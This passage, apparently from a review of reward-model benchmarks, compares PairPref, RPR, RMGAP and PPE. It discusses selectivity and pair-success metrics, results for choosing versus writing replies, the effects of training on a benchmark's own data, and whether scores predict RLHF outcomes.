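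$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\mathbb{I}\,[\,t_g(p_1)=t_g(p_2)=t_g(p_3)\,],$$

where $t_g(p)$ is the response that the model ranks first under wording $p$. Random choices would agree $1/16$ of the time, or 6.25%. A scorer that ignores the prompt would still get 100%, so the benchmark should also report how often the intended response comes first under all three wordings. That figure can't exceed best-of-N accuracy, and the distance between the two shows how many correct choices depend on the phrasing.

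### Choosing a reply and writing one

PairPref has a second version in which the model writes its own answer instead of choosing among the four prepared replies. Lu and colleagues found much lower success rates when models wrote their own:

| Model | Selectivity, choosing (points) | Pair success, choosing | Pairs scored, writing | Used preference in both, writing | Pair success, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
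| Claude Opus 5 | 64.9 | 66.4% | 1,067 | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.6 | 59.5% | 1,091 | 83.6% | 10.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.6 | 57.9% | 1,068 | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 56.6 | 58.4% | 1,056 | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.0 | 57.9% | 1,065 | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.5 | 55.2% | 1,107 | 81.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.3 | 54.1% | 1,011 | 81.2% | 12.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 17.7 | 23.6% | 1,153 | 92.0% | 3.6% |

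Selectivity is how much more often a model follows a preference when it applies than when it doesn't. A model that always follows the preference scores zero, as does one that never follows it.

Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which a model follows the preference only in the right situation, and $b$ the share in which it follows it only in the wrong one. Pairs in which it does the same thing both times contribute zero, so selectivity is $a - b$. A model with $a = 20\%$ and $b = 0$ has the same selectivity as one with $a = 60\%$ and $b = 40\%$, even though the first rarely adapts to the situation and the second often does but frequently in the wrong direction.

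Pair success requires an acceptable reply in both situations, so it's stricter than averaging the scores for the two. Grok 4.6 makes the right decision about the preference in 75.1% of situations of one kind and 42.6% of the other, an average of 59%, but succeeds on only 23.6% of pairs. If its two choices were independent, it would succeed on about 32%. It does worse because it tends to treat both situations alike, which is the failure PairPref's paired design is meant to detect.

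The middle of the ranking is less certain than it would be with 1,227 independent pairs. The pairs cover only 45 preferences, and a model that misjudges one preference may fail on many related pairs. Lu and colleagues account for this by resampling whole preferences, which gives Claude's selectivity a 95% interval of 58.2 to 70.6 points. The intervals for the six models below it, down to Qwen 3.8 Max, all overlap.

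DeepSeek V4 Flash judges whether each written answer uses the preference and whether it suits the situation. A pair succeeds if both answers suit their situations and the model uses the preference where it applies but not where it doesn't. In most pairs, the models used the preference in both answers.

The models appear to follow the preference because it is in memory, not because they would recommend the same thing to anyone. On a 0-to-100 scale of how much an answer relies on the preference, six models averaged 78 to 88 in the situations that supported it. When the researchers removed the memories, the averages fell to between 11 and 16.

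Lu and colleagues exclude a pair if either written answer offers both options without choosing, as in "Choose X if alone, but Y if with company." The user has already said which situation applies, so such an answer fails to make the decision. Excluding the pair avoids having to classify the answer as using or rejecting the preference. But each model's rate then covers a different set of pairs, and a model could improve its rate by hedging on hard ones. Hedged answers and invalid outputs together remove 6% of pairs for Grok 4.6 and 18% for Qwen 3.8 Max. If all excluded pairs counted as failures, success rates would range from about 3.4% to 15.9% instead of 3.6% to 18.3%.

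### What a list of candidates gives away

Lu and colleagues note that the two success rates aren't directly comparable because the scoring rules and the sets of pairs differ. But we can look within the pairs that had usable written answers, without comparing the two rates. Claude chose correctly in both situations in 719 of these pairs, and in 641 of those (89%) it also used the preference in both of its own answers. Across the eight models, this figure ranges from 72% to 92%.

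A list of candidate responses shows the model that it can set the preference aside, and what a suitable answer of that kind looks like. When writing its own response, the model has to come up with that option itself. Asking directly about the preference also helps. In a separate test, a classifier given the situation judged whether the preference was relevant and, separately, whether it should apply. It judged that the preference should apply in 87.9% of the situations that called for it and 25.2% of those that didn't, close to the selectivity of the best models when they choose from a list.

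The list also leaves out answers that its designers didn't think of or didn't want. In the coffee item, when the user could afford only the self-serve urn, Claude chose the listed reply recommending house drip coffee. When Claude wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn, spend the credit on a pastry and walk to another coffee shop later. The automatic judge marked this answer as not fitting the situation. Someone who "only drinks hand-poured" might well prefer that advice, so the failure may reflect how the designers saw the situation as much as a mistake by the model.

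The rules for the two versions may also score the same answer differently. In the noodle-restaurant item, the medium-heat hot pot is an acceptable choice when the user shares the bowl. If a model wrote that answer itself, the judge might fail it for relying implicitly on the user's love of spicy food, because any reliance on that preference counts as a failure when the bowl is shared. Running the judge on PairPref's prepared replies would show how often this happens.

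No human annotator checked the judge's decisions about written answers. Models use the preference in both situations so often that moderate judging errors probably wouldn't reverse the pattern, but they could easily change a success rate of 4% or 18%. The instructions also affect success rates. When Lu and colleagues told models that a true preference may not apply to the current task, GPT-6 Astra's success rate for written answers rose from 17.9% to 26.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 13.5% to 11.9%.

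### What training on a benchmark's own data changes

RPR raises a different question about what a score means, because its developers also used it for training. The Mistral reward model's large gain on the scenarios may come from reading contexts better or from learning GPT-4 Turbo's writing habits. Its results on other test sets help to separate these explanations. In the table, the model without RPR trained on three other preference datasets:

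| Test, with context | Before training | Trained with RPR | Trained without RPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR scenarios | 74.9% | 96.2% | 86.1% |
| Multifaceted Bench | 67.9% | 78.7% | 84.7% |
| HHH | 90.5% | 91.9% | 91.0% |
| RewardBench | 83.3% | 87.1% | 86.2% |

The gain of 10.8 points on Multifaceted Bench is the best evidence that training on RPR teaches something general, since other researchers designed that dataset and it contains different kinds of context. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote the system messages in that dataset too, so some of the gain could still come from familiarity with GPT-4 Turbo's writing. The 84.7% in the last column isn't a fair comparison because that model was trained on data from the same source as the test.

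The gains are smaller on HHH and RewardBench. HHH contains about 220 human comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so a 1.4-point gain is about three comparisons. On RewardBench, training with RPR adds 3.8 points, but training without it adds 2.9. These tests leave less room for improvement because the untrained model already does well and the context often states a general standard, such as refusing dangerous requests.

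The influence of RPR's conventions is clearer in a smaller model. After training on RPR, the small Gemma model scores 90.9% on the scenarios, 16 points above the much larger Mistral model without that training. On Multifaceted Bench, the two score about the same (68.1% and 67.9%), and on HHH, the trained Gemma model scores 76.0%, 14.5 points behind Mistral. If the RPR score measured only a general ability to apply preferences, Gemma should have kept a large lead on at least one of the other tests.

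Both explanations are therefore probably right in part. A score on RPR means something different for a model that has trained on RPR, so developers of a new reward model should say whether they trained it on RPR. To find out how much of the improvement is general, researchers could test the trained models on contexts and responses written by people.

### Synthetic preferences and human votes

Zhou and Li describe RMGAP as a test of generalization "across diverse preferences". Its preferences are combinations of five style dimensions, which language models expressed in English. Zhou and Li acknowledge that this leaves out factors such as culture and the user's background, and that people's tastes don't come in five fixed levels. A high score would be good evidence that a reward model adapts to requests for different styles, but weak evidence that it knows when a nutrition student wants historical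 facts or when a diner should choose a milder dish.

Benchmarks built on human votes have the opposite strengths. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* (Frick, Li and colleagues) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which contains 16,038 human preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, with responses from 20 language models and conversations in more than 121 languages. Real users wrote the prompts and chose between the replies, so the pairs reflect preferences people actually had.

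The user who votes knows why they asked, but the prompt may not include the reason. A vote for the shorter reply is recorded the same way whether the user was in a hurry or thought it was more accurate. A reward model can do well by predicting what most users like. On 1,000 Chatbot Arena votes, the untrained Mistral reward model agreed with the user 77.6% of the time without any added context, compared with 51.0% on RPR.

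Pitis and colleagues tried to recover the missing context by having GPT-4 write it. When GPT-4 saw only the prompt and the two replies, its context raised the RPR-trained model's agreement with users' votes only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which reply the user had chosen, agreement rose to 90.9%. This suggests that users' unstated intentions could account for many of the votes that reward models get wrong. It could also mean that GPT-4 described the chosen reply closely enough to identify it, whatever the user's real reason for choosing it.

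PPE avoids some of this uncertainty with a second set of 2,555 prompts that have verifiable answers, each with 32 responses sampled from a single model. This is closer to real best-of-N sampling than RMGAP is, because a reward model in use normally chooses among one model's attempts at the same request. RMGAP's four responses are designed to differ, so the benchmark tests larger differences in style than a reward model would usually encounter.

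### Whether scores predict the results of training

Developers use reward models to train language models and to select among their responses. RMGAP tests neither use, and Zhou and Li leave the effect on training to future work.

Zhou and colleagues had reward models choose among several responses to prompts from other benchmarks, then compared the quality of the chosen responses with each reward model's rank on RMB. They report a positive correlation, stronger than the one for RewardBench, and their best-of-N measure predicted that quality better than pairwise accuracy did. This supports using best-of-N accuracy to choose a reward model for best-of-N sampling. It is weaker evidence about training, because the benchmark and the outcome both involve choosing from a short list of finished responses.

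Frick and colleagues also compare PPE's measures with the performance of language models after reinforcement learning from human feedback. This is the more demanding test because the language model produces new responses during training and moves toward whatever the reward model scores highly, which can expose faults that a fixed list of candidates can't. For example, a reward model could rank all four armed-robbery explanations correctly and still give a higher score to a text that repeats "in standard legal terminology" in every sentence. The benchmark wouldn't detect this fault unless one of its candidates had it.

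Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose one reward model gives the intended response 2.0 and the others 1.9, while another gives it 5 and the others 0. Both models count as correct on this item. In training, the second would push the language model much harder toward the intended style, unless the training method rescales the scores.

To test directly whether a contrastive benchmark predicts something users notice, researchers could take several reward models with different scores on it and train a copy of the same language model against each, using the same prompts and settings. The copies would then answer new requests from people with stated needs, and those people would judge whether the answers suited them. If the benchmark is predictive, the copies trained with higher-scoring reward models would serve them better.
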